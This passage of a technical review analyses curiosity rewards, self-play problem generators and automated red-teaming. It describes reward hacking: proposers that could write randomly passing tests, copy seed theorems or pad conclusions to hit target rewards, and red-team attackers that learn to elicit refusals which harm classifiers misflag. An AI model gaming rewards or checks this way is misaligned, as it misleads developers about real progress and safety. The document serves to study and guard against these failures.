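log p(D | θ) = −c log MSE(θ) + constant.

They then define r as the average of log MSE(θ) over the learner's beliefs before it sees the data, minus log MSE for parameters chosen to fit the data, in practice the best-fitting ones. Under these assumptions they prove that

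r ≥ information gain / c,

and, under a further mild condition, that r is zero exactly when the information gain is zero.

The reward is described as a "monotone indicator" of information gain, which would mean that it never falls when the information gain rises. A lower bound doesn't guarantee this.

| Equally likely models beforehand | How well the data fit | Information gain | r |
|---|---|---|---|
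| Two | A million times more probable under one model than under the other | 1.0 bit | 6.9 |
| Four | A hundred times more probable under one model than under each of the others | 1.8 bits | 3.5 |

The second case provides more information but earns about half the reward. The theorem holds in both cases because r is above the bound. It therefore shows only that a large information gain guarantees at least a certain reward, and that a reward of zero means the learner gained no information. A large reward may still come with little information.

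The theorem's r also differs somewhat from the reward the agent receives. r is an average over many possible models, while the error model averages the errors of an actual model over recent observations. The agent's reward can be negative, as the example with static shows, but r cannot.

A second theorem is meant to show that the error model is necessary. Hou and colleagues argue that without the error model's averaging, the reward could be negative even though the learner had gained information. The proof works only if an earlier model fits the data better than the chosen parameters do, which is impossible if those parameters are the best-fitting ones. There is still a practical reason to use the error model, because averaging makes the estimate of the old error less noisy.

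### Tests of Learning Progress Monitoring

Hou and colleagues first compared the rewards for predictable and random changes between handwritten digits. With their method, both rewards reached zero after about 150 training steps. Noise subtraction took about 400 steps. Until then, it rewarded the two kinds of change differently, which could have drawn an agent towards the noise.

In MountainCar, an agent drives a car in a valley, and the researchers counted how many of 100 regions of position and speed it reached. The noisy version added an action that froze the car and replaced the observation with random numbers, so the agent explored nothing while using it. They ran each method five times.

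| Method | Coverage without noise | Coverage with noise | Relative fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learning Progress Monitoring | 76.5 ± 9.1% | 67.0 ± 14.6% | 12.4% |
| Ensemble variance | 91.2 ± 2.0% | 61.0 ± 5.0% | 33.1% |
| Random network distillation | 45.5 ± 14.5% | 28.0 ± 10.1% | 38.5% |
| Noise subtraction | 33.0 ± 12.3% | 13.2 ± 4.6% | 60.0% |
| Action-based features | 90.9 ± 5.1% | 12.8 ± 3.2% | 85.9% |

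Learning Progress Monitoring lost the least coverage, but it started well below the ensembles. With noise, it led them by 6 points, but the ranges overlap, so five runs don't establish which explores more. The results are much clearer for action-based features, which went from nearly the best coverage to the worst.

The next test used a three-room maze with 2,176 positions and ten runs per condition. In one condition, a wall in the middle room showed random pixels. In another, a random photograph replaced the agent's view when it stood idle. Learning Progress Monitoring visited the most positions in both, averaging 1,434 and 1,340. According to the paper's text, it also did best without noise, but the paper's figure shows a higher result, 1,276, for a method that rewards observations far from those earlier in the episode. The reported average for Learning Progress Monitoring over all three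 conditions, 1,347.6, implies about 1,269 without noise.

In Atari games, agents also received the game score as a reward, and idle actions again brought up photographs. Learning Progress Monitoring had the highest score in four of six comparisons. With noise, its score fell by 3.9 per cent in Space Invaders and 4.7 per cent in UpNDown, and rose by 0.3 per cent in Ms. Pac-Man. The method that scored highest in Space Invaders without noise scored zero when noise was added.

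### Adding noise as a diagnostic

In each of these experiments, the researcher adds a source of pure noise to an environment, then measures how much reward the agent earns from it or how much time the agent spends on it. A run without the noise shows how well the method explores otherwise, and an agent that moves randomly shows how much time an agent would spend on the noise by chance. The agent can't learn anything from the noise, so any lasting attraction to it is a fault in the reward.

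Bhaskara and Wang provide one of the clearest examples because they measured both where the agent went and what its model learned. The table shows averages over five runs, with time measured over the last 5,000 steps.

| Reward | Time in the learnable half | Final error on learnable pictures |
|---|---|---|
| None (random movement) | 42.6% | 2.35 |
| Prediction error | about 0% | 7.11 |
| One-step fall in error | 32.2% | 2.94 |
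| Rarely visited cells | 58.7% | 5.59 |
| Random network distillation on position | 52.8% | 2.22 |
| Random network distillation on pictures | 1.3% | 6.84 |
| Learned baseline, separate for each cell | 32.0% | 1.91 |
| Learned baseline from a neural network | 70.9% | 1.86 |
| Known noise level | 95.3% | 1.74 |

Time spent in the learnable half is a misleading measure of learning here. The baseline with a separate estimate for each cell led to the third-lowest error, even though the agent spent only 32 per cent of its late steps in that half. Rewarding rarely visited cells kept the agent there for 58.7 per cent of the time, but the error was more than twice that of random movement. Bhaskara and Wang attribute this to time wasted on noisy cells. That can't be the full explanation, because the randomly moving agent spent more late steps on those cells and still produced a better model. Random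 movement was also unusually effective because the grid has no walls.

Game scores can also be a misleading measure of exploration. In the Atari game Bank Heist, a getaway car robs banks in a maze, and the banks move to random places whenever the car leaves and returns. Mavor-Parker and colleagues found that an agent using action-based features repeatedly drove in and out, dropping dynamite whose explosions it couldn't predict. Its score rose because banks sometimes reappeared on top of the car, but it covered much less of the maze. Subtracting predicted noise made the agent cover more of the maze but score less.

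A method can also pass the diagnostic without being useful. Blad and colleagues let an agent divide its training between four groups of images, with 0, 50, 67 and 75 per cent irreducible noise in their labels. When the reward was prediction error, the agent strongly favoured the noisiest group, and its loss during training was 23 per cent higher than with equal shares. With their parameter-based score as the reward, the shares stayed nearly equal, so the agent avoided the extra loss but learned no faster than one with no curiosity reward.

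The kind of noise matters too. When Joseph and colleagues added noise to a button puzzle, random network distillation kept most of its coverage, although similar noise had ruined it in MiniGrid. One combined method covered more of the puzzle with noise than without, which the researchers couldn't explain. In each of these papers, the researchers' own method did best overall under noise, so comparisons by researchers with no method of their own would be valuable.

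### Language-model agents

Researchers have begun to apply curiosity rewards to agents built on language models. *What You Think is What You See* (2026) gives agents that process images and text a reward for prediction error, which it treats as a sign of reducible uncertainty. This assumption fails in front of a noisy television. The paper reports a different problem, "curiosity drain", in which the small network that makes the predictions learns so quickly that the reward fades early. *Sampling Is Not Curiosity* (2026) discusses the noisy television and favours rewarding an agent for what it is coming to understand over what surprises it.

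Language-model agents may investigate too little without a curiosity reward. In *Agents Explore but Agents Ignore* (2026), researchers placed a file containing the solution in the environment of command-line tasks. The model gpt-oss-120b interacted with the file in about 37 per cent of first attempts, and in 95 per cent when told to run it.

That experiment measures whether an agent notices something useful, not whether noise distracts it. To test for distraction, a researcher could give the agent one tool that returns new random text on each call and another that returns unfamiliar but learnable information. Comparing the share of calls to the random tool with and without the curiosity reward would show whether the reward draws the agent to noise.

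## Problem generators rewarded for a solver's uncertainty

Hard problems with reliable answers are expensive to collect, so researchers have begun using reinforcement learning to train a problem proposer and a solver together. Most of these systems reward the proposer for problems that the solver gets right on only some attempts, because the solver learns little from problems it always or never solves.

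### The loop in R-Zero

Huang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *R-Zero*, start with two copies of one language model and no problems or answers written by people. Each round has four steps:

1. The proposer writes mathematics questions, and the solver answers each one ten times.
2. The solver's most common answer becomes the pseudo-label. The proposer earns the most when half of the ten answers match it.
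3. After this training, the proposer writes 8,000 new questions. The system keeps those for which three to seven of ten answers match the pseudo-label.
4. The solver trains on these questions, earning 1 for each answer that matches the pseudo-label and 0 for any other.

If p̂ is the share of answers that match the pseudo-label, the reward in the second step is

reward = 1 − 2 × |p̂ − ½|,

minus a penalty for questions worded like many others in the same batch.

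After three rounds, the average score of a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model on seven mathematics benchmarks rose from 42.6 to 49.9 per cent. It rose only to 45.0 per cent with questions from an untrained proposer.

This loop never checks an answer against anything outside the solver. The paper calls p̂ the solver's accuracy, but it measures only how consistent the solver's answers are. Suppose the proposer writes "Choose 1 or 2 at random", and the solver picks each number half of the time. If its ten answers split evenly, the proposer earns the maximum reward of 1. The split is often uneven by chance, so the average reward is 0.75, the same as for some real problems.

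| Question | Average reward | Chance of passing the filter | How often the pseudo-label is right, if kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| The solver is right half of the time, and its wrong answers all differ | 0.75 | 89% | Always |
| The solver is right half of the time and otherwise makes one particular mistake | 0.75 | 89% | Half of the time |
| The solver makes one particular mistake half of the time, and its other answers all differ | 0.75 | 89% | Never |
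| "Choose 1 or 2 at random" | 0.75 | 89% | No answer is right |
| "Choose 1, 2 or 3 at random" | 0.87 | 99% | No answer is right |

The random choice among three numbers earns more reward than any of the real problems, because the most common of three equally likely answers usually gets four to six of the ten votes. If "2" gets the most votes, the solver trains to answer "2", which is no better than "1" or "3". Once the solver always gives the same answer, the question stops earning a reward, but the proposer can write another about colours or playing cards. These figures are illustrative, since real models don't pick numbers evenly and R-Zero asks its proposer for mathematics problems.

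Huang and colleagues note that the filter in the third step also removes bad questions, since very low agreement often means that a question is ambiguous. This seems to help. The model's average on general reasoning benchmarks rose from 26.3 per cent to 31.2 with the filter, but only to 26.7 without it. However, the filter catches only questions that produce many different answers, so a question with two or three equally plausible answers passes easily.

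### Less accurate labels in later rounds

Huang and colleagues checked the pseudo-labels on a sample of 200 questions from each of the first three rounds, treating GPT-4o's answers as the truth. The pseudo-labels were right 79 per cent of the time in the first round, 69 per cent in the second and 63 per cent in the third. With samples of this size, the fall is too large to be sampling error.

The questions also became harder. The solver from the first round scored 59 per cent on the first set and 47 per cent on the third. Harder questions would be a success for the proposer, but they make the majority vote less reliable, so the solver trains on more wrong labels.

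GPT-4o probably makes more mistakes on harder questions, so some of the pseudo-labels counted as wrong in the third round may be right. It will also usually answer a question that has no answer, and the pseudo-label may match its response by luck. The figures therefore don't separate questions that the solver got wrong from questions that have no right answer. Mathematicians could separate them by sorting a sample of the questions into valid and invalid.

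Every model the researchers trained for longer eventually got worse. The smallest, with 0.6 billion parameters, peaked in the first round, and the 4-billion-parameter model peaked in the third. Falling label accuracy is a plausible cause, but the timing alone doesn't establish it.

### The proposer's best solve rate

A program can check some answers, which removes the need for a vote. Wei, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Training Superintelligent Software Agents through Self-Play SWE-RL*, train a single model to put bugs into real software and to repair them. As proposer, the model submits a change that breaks the software, along with tests that detect the damage. As solver, it makes eight attempts at a repair, and an attempt succeeds if all of the tests pass. If s is the solve rate, the share of attempts that succeed, the proposer's reward is

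- −1 if the bug fails a set of automatic checks;
- −0.8 if s is 0 or 1;
- 1 − 1.8s otherwise.

This reward seems to favour bugs that the solver can almost never repair. But if the chance of success on each attempt is tiny, all eight attempts will usually fail, and the proposer gets −0.8. When each attempt succeeds with probability p, the average reward for a valid bug is

R(p) = 1 − 1.8p − 1.8(1 − p)⁸.

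| Chance that an attempt succeeds | Average reward |
|---|---|
| 5% | −0.28 |
| 20% | 0.34 |
| 26% | 0.37 |
| 50% | 0.09 |
| 80% | −0.44 |

Wei and colleagues put the best target solve rate at around 0.2. Solving the equation gives 0.26, though the curve is nearly flat between the two. Either way, the proposer has one best solve rate, and its reward doesn't depend on how it reaches that rate.

In an appendix, Wei and colleagues describe two ways a capable proposer could hit the target without teaching the solver anything. The simpler is to write a test that draws a random number and passes with exactly the desired probability. The solver's repairs then don't affect the result, and the proposer earns its best average reward however good the solver becomes.

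Obvious countermeasures don't close this loophole. If the rules require a test to give the same result every time it runs on the same code, the proposer can calculate the "random" number from the text of the code. Each repair then gets a fixed verdict, but the verdicts still vary unpredictably between repairs. If the original software has to pass, the proposer can write the test to detect that version and always pass it. Even if the proposer can't change the tests, it can hide a random failure inside the software and scramble the rest of the code until the solver can't find it.

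The other strategy uses real problems of one kind whose difficulty can be adjusted. If the solver struggles with long multiplication, the proposer can lengthen the numbers until the solve rate earns the reward, and lengthen them again whenever the solver improves. It can also chain problems together. If the solver gets each of three independent problems right 60 per cent of the time, it will solve a single problem that requires all three answers 22 per cent of the time. Every problem has a correct, checkable answer, but the solver practises one narrow skill until it stops improving.

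The analysis is theoretical, and the paper reports no proposer that learned to write random tests. Wei and colleagues add that a proposer, however intelligent, might never find such a strategy if it didn't know how its reward worked. They still conclude that, unlike training for chess or Go, this kind of training should stop well before the proposer plays optimally. They recommend basing problems on large, varied collections of real material, keeping the proposer close to its original instructions, and continuing to use human language data if the model has to communicate with people.

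*Guided Self-Evolving LLMs with Minimal Human Supervision* (2025) applies the first of these recommendations to R-Zero. Each request to the proposer includes a few human-written examples, and the solver trains on medium-difficulty problems from both the human-written and generated sets.

An experiment by Wei and colleagues suggests a simpler safeguard. They replaced the reward above with one that depends only on whether a bug passes the automatic checks, and the trained model did almost as well. They suggest that the solve rate from eight attempts is too noisy for the proposer to learn what makes a bug useful. If so, dropping the solve rate from the reward would remove the incentive to manipulate it with little loss in performance. The proposer would still change during training, because it shares its parameters with the solver.

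### Disagreement among several solvers

Selvendran and Zhang (2026), in *Beyond Uncertainty*, keep R-Zero's loop but add a reward for questions on which three solvers give different answers. The first solver is the Qwen model from an earlier round, and the second is the same model sampled more randomly. The third is Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a smaller model from another developer. Each gives ten answers, and its most common one counts as its vote. The reward is

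reward = min(p̂, 1 − p̂) + 0.5 × disagreement − repetition penalty,

where p̂ now covers all 30 answers. Disagreement is the entropy of the three votes, scaled to lie between 0 and 1. It is 0 if the votes match, 0.58 if they split two to one, and 1 if all three differ.

A random choice between 1 and 2 still does well under this rule, with an average reward of about 0.64 before the repetition penalty. A question that the Qwen model always answers correctly and Llama always answers wrongly gets nearly as much, 0.62, because its 20 to 10 split gives 0.33 for uncertainty and 0.29 for disagreement. R-Zero's own rule would correctly give that question no reward, since the Qwen model has nothing to learn from it. If Llama is right and the Qwen model is wrong, the question could teach the Qwen model something, but the two Qwen solvers outvote Llama, so the pseudo-label is wrong.

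The resulting solver averaged 45.7 per cent across three sets of competition mathematics, a gain of 1.34 points over R-Zero's 44.4. It lost 0.6 points on GSM8K, a set of easier word problems. Some of the gain may come from extra training, because the baseline was a solver after one round of R-Zero, while the new solver came from an additional round of proposer and solver training.

Selvendran and Zhang cite R-Zero's falling label accuracy as a reason for their method, but they don't report label accuracy for their own questions. Average disagreement rose from 0.61 to 0.72 during the proposer's training. Harder problems could explain the rise, but so could more ambiguous problems or a larger share of problems that exploit Llama's weaknesses.

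### Checking that a problem has an answer

A data gate controls which problems enter the training set, regardless of the rewards the proposer and solver receive. *Survive or Collapse* (Pu, Weng and colleagues, 2026) tested how much protection such a gate gives. The proposer writes a short Python program with an input, and the solver predicts what the program will print. The gate runs each program twice and admits it only if it finishes and prints the same thing both times.

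The researchers varied the rewards as well as the gate. The solver earned its reward either for matching the program's real output or for agreeing with its own other answers. The proposer's reward was one minus the solver's accuracy, measured against either the real output or the output the proposer had claimed. They repeated the experiment in a small artificial language in which every valid program outputs exactly one whole number.

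| Proposer's reward relies on | Solver's reward relies on | Gate | Accuracy, Python | Accuracy, artificial language |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real output | Real output | On | 71% | 61% |
| Real output | Agreement | On | 67% | 63% |
| Proposer's claim | Agreement | On | 67% | 60% |
| Real output | Real output | Off | 0.2% | 50% |
| Proposer's claim | Real output | Off | 0.6% | 58% |
| Real output | Agreement | Off | 0.2% | 38% |
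| Proposer's claim | Agreement | Off | 0.7% | 18% |

Before training, accuracy was about 14 per cent in Python and 53 per cent in the artificial language. Every combination of rewards raised accuracy when the gate was used, but all four Python runs collapsed without it.

They collapsed in two ways. When the solver's reward depended on agreement, its answers converged on a single wrong one, and within about 200 steps it was earning nearly the full reward with almost no accuracy. When the reward depended on the real output, the proposer filled the training set with programs whose output varied from run to run, for example because it depended on Python's randomised ordering. These programs closely resemble the random test that Wei and colleagues describe. It is unclear whether the proposer wrote them in pursuit of the reward or drifted towards them, but no solver can reliably predict their output,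 so they earn the proposer a high reward.

The artificial language can't produce such programs. In that language, solvers with a reward based on the real output stayed near their starting accuracy even without a gate, while solvers rewarded for agreement still fell well below theirs. Solvers rewarded based on the real output therefore don't need a gate if the environment guarantees one answer per problem.

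The gate also has to be strict. Pu and colleagues tested the version in which neither reward relied on the real output, letting through a fixed share of the programs that should have failed. At 5 per cent, accuracy barely changed, from 67.4 to 66.8 per cent, but the gap between the solver's reward and its accuracy on the training problems grew from 0.16 to 0.44. Accuracy was still 65.1 per cent when 20 per cent of these programs got through, but only 0.4 per cent when 40 per cent did. Even at 40 per cent, a broader average that included other tasks stayed slightly above its starting value, so a developer watching only that average would have missed the collapse.

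Late errors may be harmful too. When the researchers used a strict gate for 150 steps and then let through 5 per cent, accuracy at step 500 was 48 per cent, compared with 69 per cent when the gate stayed strict. Oddly, this did more damage than letting through 5 per cent from the beginning, though chance differences between runs may explain part of it.

Running a program twice shows whether its output is stable, but not whether predicting that output is worth learning. A program that prints a cryptographic hash of its input would pass the check because the same input always gives the same hash, but the hash looks random, so a solver could almost never predict it. The check also can't prevent the proposer from running out of new programs. Late in training, fewer than 1 per cent of its programs were entering the training set.

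### Scoring the quality of problems

Formal mathematics offers an even stronger check than running a program, because a proof checker such as Lean accepts a proof only if every step is valid, so a random answer gets no reward. Even so, *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance* (Bailey, Wen and colleagues, 2026) found that the proposer's problems got worse during long training runs.

They wanted a model with 7 billion parameters to prove as many as possible of 3,323 theorems. For each theorem it had not yet proved, the proposer wrote a simpler, related one for the solver to practise on. A third copy of the model, the guide, scored each new theorem for how relevant it was to the target and how clearly it was stated. The proposer's reward was

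reward = difficulty × guide's score,

where difficulty is one minus the solve rate. It counts as zero if the solver never succeeds or if the theorem is among the easiest 30 per cent in its batch.

When the researchers removed the guide's score, the proposer produced many more theorems that the solver could train on, but the solver proved fewer of the targets. Over 80 per cent of the new theorems eventually had conclusions of the form "A or B or C", compared with under 10 per cent of the targets, and their conclusions were nearly ten times as long as the targets'. Adding clauses is an easy way to adjust difficulty, much like lengthening the numbers in a multiplication. With the guide, both measures stayed close to those of the targets.

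Bailey and colleagues estimate from fitted curves that the solver would eventually prove 67.1 per cent of the targets with the guide and 65.5 per cent without it. The estimates vary by about 1.1 points depending on which data are fitted, so the gap of 1.6 points is only slightly larger than the uncertainty. The version with the guide was ahead throughout training, which is better evidence that the guide helps. Showing the proposer an unproved target mattered more than the guide did. When the proposer saw no targets and there was no guide, the solver did no better than with ordinary reinforcement learning on the targets alone.

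The guide is another evaluator that the proposer could learn to exploit. Bailey and colleagues wrote its instructions after a long trial run, in which they read the generated theorems and identified flaws for the guide to penalize. It therefore protects best against flaws that somebody has already noticed. They kept the guide fixed during training but expect harder targets to need one that learns which problems help.

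### Rewarding problems that help with reference problems

Two problems with the same solve rate can differ greatly in what a solver learns from them. *CompassPlay* (2026) directly estimates whether training on a new problem would also help with a set of reference problems. Similarly, in active learning, expected predictive information gain scores an example by how much its label would reveal about the inputs that matter.

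The estimate compares two gradients. Let g be the gradient from the new problem with a verified solution, and let g_ref be the average gradient from the reference problems with their correct solutions. A small step of size η on the new problem reduces the model's loss on the reference problems by approximately

η × (g · g_ref).

The dot product multiplies the two gradients parameter by parameter and adds up the results. It is large when the gradients point in similar directions, but also when g is simply large, so the reward uses the cosine of the angle between them:

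reward = (g · g_ref) / (‖g‖ × ‖g_ref‖).

Suppose a model has only two parameters and the reference gradient is (1, 0). A problem with the gradient (2, 0) has a dot product of 2 and a cosine of 1. A problem with the gradient (6, 8) has a dot product of 6, but most of its effect is on the other parameter, and its cosine is 0.6. The second problem therefore ranks higher by dot product but lower by cosine. In single training runs, the cosine led to scores 2.3 points higher in coding and 3.0 points higher in mathematics.

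The proposer earns this reward only for problems that the solver gets right on some attempts but not all. A program or proof checker still has to verify the solutions, because the gradient from a wrong answer would measure progress toward that wrong answer.

In the coding experiment, the researchers used one 7-billion-parameter model as both proposer and solver. They trained it only on problems about Python programs. The reference set was 32 mathematics problems that the proposer never saw. They compared their reward with a difficulty reward, equal to one minus the solve rate, from an earlier system called Absolute Zero. The table gives average accuracy over three coding and five mathematics benchmarks, with the standard deviation where there were three runs.

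| Proposer's reward | Coding | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|
| Before any training | 46.6% | 40.5% |
| None (one run) | 55.0% | 48.0% |
| Difficulty | 56.9 ± 0.7% | 47.7 ± 1.1% |
| Gradient alignment | 58.4 ± 0.2% | 50.4 ± 2.9% |

Gradient alignment beat the difficulty reward by 1.5 points in coding and 2.7 in mathematics. The coding gain is clearer, because the mathematics gain was about as large as the variation between runs. In mathematics, the difficulty reward did no better than giving the proposer no reward, although that comparison comes from a single run. The unrewarded proposer also kept changing, because it shared its parameters with a solver that was still learning.

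Computing the gradients also takes time. A full run took 95 GPU-hours with gradient alignment and 71 with the difficulty reward. After 40 GPU-hours, the difficulty reward was ahead by 1.8 points in coding and 0.5 in mathematics. After 69 GPU-hours, gradient alignment led by 1.0 points in coding and 0.7 in mathematics. For a developer with a fixed compute budget, the advantage of gradient alignment is therefore about one point at most.

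A method called SOAR measures learning progress more directly, by training a copy of the solver on a group of new problems and testing it on the reference set. When the researchers rebuilt it, 20 steps took 109 GPU-hours and the final scores were below those of the untrained model. They ran it once and had to change several details, so the result is better evidence of how much compute SOAR needs than of how well it can work.

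### When the proposer can see its reference

In a second experiment, *CompassPlay* used the theorems that Bailey and colleagues had collected. The proposer saw a seed, which was a theorem the solver had already proved, and wrote a new theorem based on it. The reference gradient came from the solver's proof of the seed. The easiest way to produce a similar gradient is to repeat the seed, and the proposer learned to do so.

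The researchers counted a new theorem as a copy if its overlap with the seed was above 0.8. Overlap is the number of distinct symbols and words that the two statements share, divided by the number that appear in either. By iteration 75, copies made up 96 per cent of the new theorems eligible for a reward. With the difficulty reward, the rate fell below 1 per cent by iteration 40. Many copies differed from their seeds only in the names of the theorem and its variables.

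The remedy multiplies the reward by a novelty factor:

reward = cosine × (1 − J).

An exact copy gets no reward, and a theorem with an overlap of 0.9 keeps a tenth of its reward. With this factor, copies stayed below 0.5 per cent from iteration 60 until training ended at iteration 150.

Novelty alone was not a useful reward. Compared with the difficulty reward, the solver had proved an average of 7.9 fewer targets with novelty alone, 3.1 more with alignment alone, and 13.6 more with both between iterations 15 and 115. These differences are small out of 3,323 targets, and each method was run only once.

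By iteration 150, the solver had proved 2,031 targets with the combined reward and 2,010 with the difficulty reward. The difference in proofs was small, even though the combined reward matched the difficulty reward's final result with 40 per cent fewer GPU-hours. New proofs come slowly late in training, so a lead of a few theorems corresponds to many hours of computing.

Hiding the reference from the proposer, as in the coding experiment, removes this shortcut, but it isn't always possible. Bailey and colleagues found that their proposer needed to see the targets. The novelty factor measures only the wording, so a proposer could restate a theorem in different symbols and keep most of the reward. However, the researchers found few pure renamings after adding the factor.

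### Keeping questions for people realistic

When the evaluator is a person, no program can check whether a generated question makes sense. Reddy and colleagues addressed part of this problem in 2020 with ReQueST, which generates hypothetical behaviour for a person to rate. They designed it for agents that might do damage while exploring, such as a car that must learn that leaving the road is bad without leaving it.

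ReQueST first learns a generative model of the environment from recorded data, covering how situations begin and how actions change them. It then searches for a sequence of imagined events that maximises

usefulness + λ × log probability,

where the probability comes from the generative model and λ sets the weight of realism. Usefulness has four versions. One is the disagreement among an ensemble of reward models, and the others favour behaviour with a high predicted reward, a low predicted reward, or little resemblance to earlier questions. The person rates the imagined behaviour, and the reward models train on the ratings before the agent acts in the real environment.

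The realism term guards against unrecognisable images like those in Baum and Lang's experiment, because the generative model gives them a low probability. In a simple navigation task and a car racing game, ReQueST learned reward models that worked better in new starting conditions than those from earlier methods. But simulated users gave all the ratings, so the experiments don't show whether people found the imagined behaviour easier to judge.

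If λ is too low, the search returns to meaningless images, but if it is too high, the search avoids rare events, including crashes that seldom appear in the recorded data but would be most useful for training the reward model. Even a realistic scene can be impossible to rate, for example when two cars approach a junction and the view doesn't show which one has the right of way.

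## Automated red-teaming and errors of the harm classifier

A proof checker can reject a flawed proof with certainty, but no program can do the same for a harmful reply. Automated red-teaming relies instead on a classifier's score, its estimate of the probability that the target's reply is harmful, and the attacker model trains to raise this score. Developers usually subtract a penalty that keeps the attacker's prompts close to natural language:

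reward = classifier's score − β × drift.

Drift measures how far the attacker has moved from its starting language model, and β sets the weight of the penalty. Many designs also add a bonus for novelty.

The classifier's finds, meaning the replies it flags as harmful, mix real failures of the target with the classifier's own mistakes.

### How many finds are real

Suppose a target writes 100,000 replies, of which 100 are harmful. A classifier catches 90 per cent of the harmful ones and wrongly flags 1 per cent of the rest. It flags 90 harmful replies and 999 harmless ones, so about 8 per cent of the replies it flags are harmful. As the target becomes safer, this share falls towards zero, because there are fewer harmful replies to catch but the classifier still wrongly flags about 1,000 harmless ones.

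| Harmful replies in 100,000 | Real finds | False finds | Share that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 9,000 | 900 | 91% |
| 1,000 | 900 | 990 | 48% |
| 100 | 90 | 999 | 8% |
| 10 | 9 | 1,000 | 0.9% |

Between the last two rows, the target's harmful replies fall by 90 per cent, but total finds fall only from 1,089 to 1,009. A developer who looked only at the total would conclude that safety training had barely helped.

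*Agentic Security* (2026) gives the general rule:

odds that a find is real = odds that a reply is harmful × (catch rate / false-flag rate).

In the example, the odds that a flagged reply is harmful are 1/999 × 90, or about one real find for every 11 false ones. The paper estimates that the simple pattern-matching scorers in most red-teaming tools catch about 90 per cent of successes but also flag about 30 per cent of harmless replies. If one reply in 1,000 is harmful, only 0.3 per cent of the replies they flag would be harmful. The researchers noticed the problem when a tool reported many successful attacks, most of which were refusals that quoted the harmful phrase.

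A classifier with many false positives can still save work if a person reads what it flags. In the example, the person would read about 12 flagged replies to find each harmful one, instead of 1,000 replies picked at random. False positives are a worse problem when the classifier's score is used as a reward.

### What training on the score changes

The 1 per cent error rate is an average over replies to ordinary prompts. Suppose one in 100 of these prompts gets a kind of refusal that the classifier wrongly flags as harmful 80 per cent of the time. These refusals account for 0.8 percentage points of the error rate. An attacker that learns to elicit them gets a flag on 80 per cent of its prompts without eliciting any harmful replies.

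*Active Attacks* gives a formula for the attacker that best satisfies the objective above:

new probability of a prompt ∝ starting probability × e^(average score / β).

If β is 0.1, a prompt with an average score of 0.8 becomes about 3,000 times as common relative to a prompt that scores zero. How this affects what the attacker finds depends on how reliably it can elicit real harm. The table compares two targets that each give 100 harmful replies to 100,000 ordinary prompts. A flag counts as a score of 1 and anything else as 0.

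| Source of the harmful replies | Real share of finds, ordinary prompts | Real share of finds, trained attacker |
|---|---|---|
| One prompt in 1,000 always elicits harm | 8% | 23% |
| One prompt in 100 elicits harm a tenth of the time | 8% | 0.01% |

For the first target, a prompt that elicits real harm scores 0.9, slightly more than a misjudged refusal, so training reinforces both. For the second, such a prompt scores only about 0.09, and the trained attacker produces almost only prompts that lead to misjudged refusals. Safety training probably moves a target from the first case towards the second, because the failures that are easiest to reproduce are also the easiest to find and remove.

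In both cases, the share of harmless replies that the classifier flags rises from 1 per cent to about 77 per cent. A developer who still assumed the original error rate would conclude that nearly every flagged reply was harmful.

### High scores for refusals

*Learning Diverse Attacks on Large Language Models for Robust Red-Teaming* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2024) describes an attacker trained against Llama-2-7b-chat, a model with safety training, and rewarded with the score from a hate-speech classifier. The attacker learned to write prompts that scored highly but elicited no harmful reply. In all four printed examples, the target refuses and names the harmful thing it declines to help with. The hate-speech classifier scored these exchanges between 0.72 and 0.96, while Llama Guard, a classifier designed for conversations with AI systems, scored them between 0 and 0.02.

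Replacing the hate-speech classifier with Llama Guard during training reduced the problem, and the new attacker found prompts that did elicit harmful replies. Lee and colleagues support this with examples but don't report how many of the attacker's finds were false positives before or after the change. They also used Llama Guard to measure the final success rates, so any of its errors that the attacker had learned to exploit would have counted as successes.

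The researchers kept the hate-speech classifier for GPT-2 and Dolly, two older models without safety training. This is consistent with the effect of base rates, since a classifier that produces mostly false positives against a safe target may be adequate against one that fails often. All of these models are now old, so the scores are weak evidence of how accurate current classifiers are.

### What a novelty bonus fixes

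An attacker rewarded only for the classifier's score tends to find one successful prompt and repeat it. Lee and colleagues trained such an attacker against Gemma-2b-it, and 98 per cent of its prompts succeeded, according to Llama Guard. But the prompts were almost identical, and they failed completely on nine of the ten other models tested.

Hong, Shenfeld and colleagues (2024), in *Curiosity-Driven Red-Teaming for Large Language Models*, adapted curiosity rewards to this problem. They added three terms to the attacker's reward:

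- a bonus for randomness in its choice of words;
- a wording term, which falls as a prompt shares more short word sequences with earlier prompts;
- a meaning term, which falls as a prompt's embedding, a list of numbers representing its meaning, gets closer to those of earlier prompts.

The two novelty terms make a successful prompt less rewarding each time the attacker repeats it. In a test with 120,000 prompts against Vicuna-7B, the method found about 50,000 different prompts whose replies scored above 0.9, while methods without these terms found about 500.

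None of the three terms depends on whether the classifier is right. If it labels refusals that mention violence as harmful, an attacker can elicit such refusals on many subjects and collect a novelty bonus for each. Lee and colleagues found that an attacker with novelty terms exploited the hate-speech classifier, as the other attackers did. When they used Llama Guard for the reward instead, the same method found no successful prompts against Llama-2-7b-chat or Gemma-2b-it.

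Novelty terms can also miss repetition. *Active Attacks* found that prompts with very different embeddings could still concentrate on a few kinds of harm, such as privacy violations. It therefore proposes measuring how widely the prompts spread across Llama Guard's harm categories. This is a better test of coverage, but it relies on the classifier to assign the categories.

### Checking one classifier against another

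Hong and colleagues knew that an attacker might exploit its reward classifier, so they compared that classifier's scores with those of two others on replies from their experiments. They found correlations of 0.95 and 0.92 and concluded that the attacker had not overfitted to a single classifier.

Correlation measures whether two sets of scores rise and fall together, so it increases when two classifiers make the same mistake. Suppose both flag the same 200 of 1,000 replies, and 100 of those 200 are harmless. Their verdicts correlate perfectly, but half of their flags are wrong. This can easily happen when classifiers learn from similar examples and react to the same offensive words. A high correlation is evidence against errors that only one classifier makes, but not against errors they share.

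As a second check, GPT-4 judged 3,000 replies from each red-teaming method. Hong and colleagues reported a precision of 0.71 and a recall of 0.94 for the reward classifier, measured on harmless replies rather than toxic ones, as is usual. Precision here is the share of replies the classifier labelled harmless that GPT-4 also judged harmless, and recall is the share of replies GPT-4 judged harmless that the classifier labelled harmless.

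As labelled, the published table of verdicts gives a less favourable result. The reward classifier flagged 44.5 per cent of the replies, and GPT-4 agreed with it on 23.6 per cent of all replies, so GPT-4 confirmed only 53 per cent of those flagged. The reported precision and recall don't quite match the table, and either those two figures or the table's axes must be swapped. If the axes are swapped, GPT-4 confirmed 87 per cent of the flagged replies, but the classifier missed nearly half of the replies that GPT-4 called toxic. GPT-4's instructions also defined toxicity broadly, including impolite text and anything that might make someone uncomfortable.

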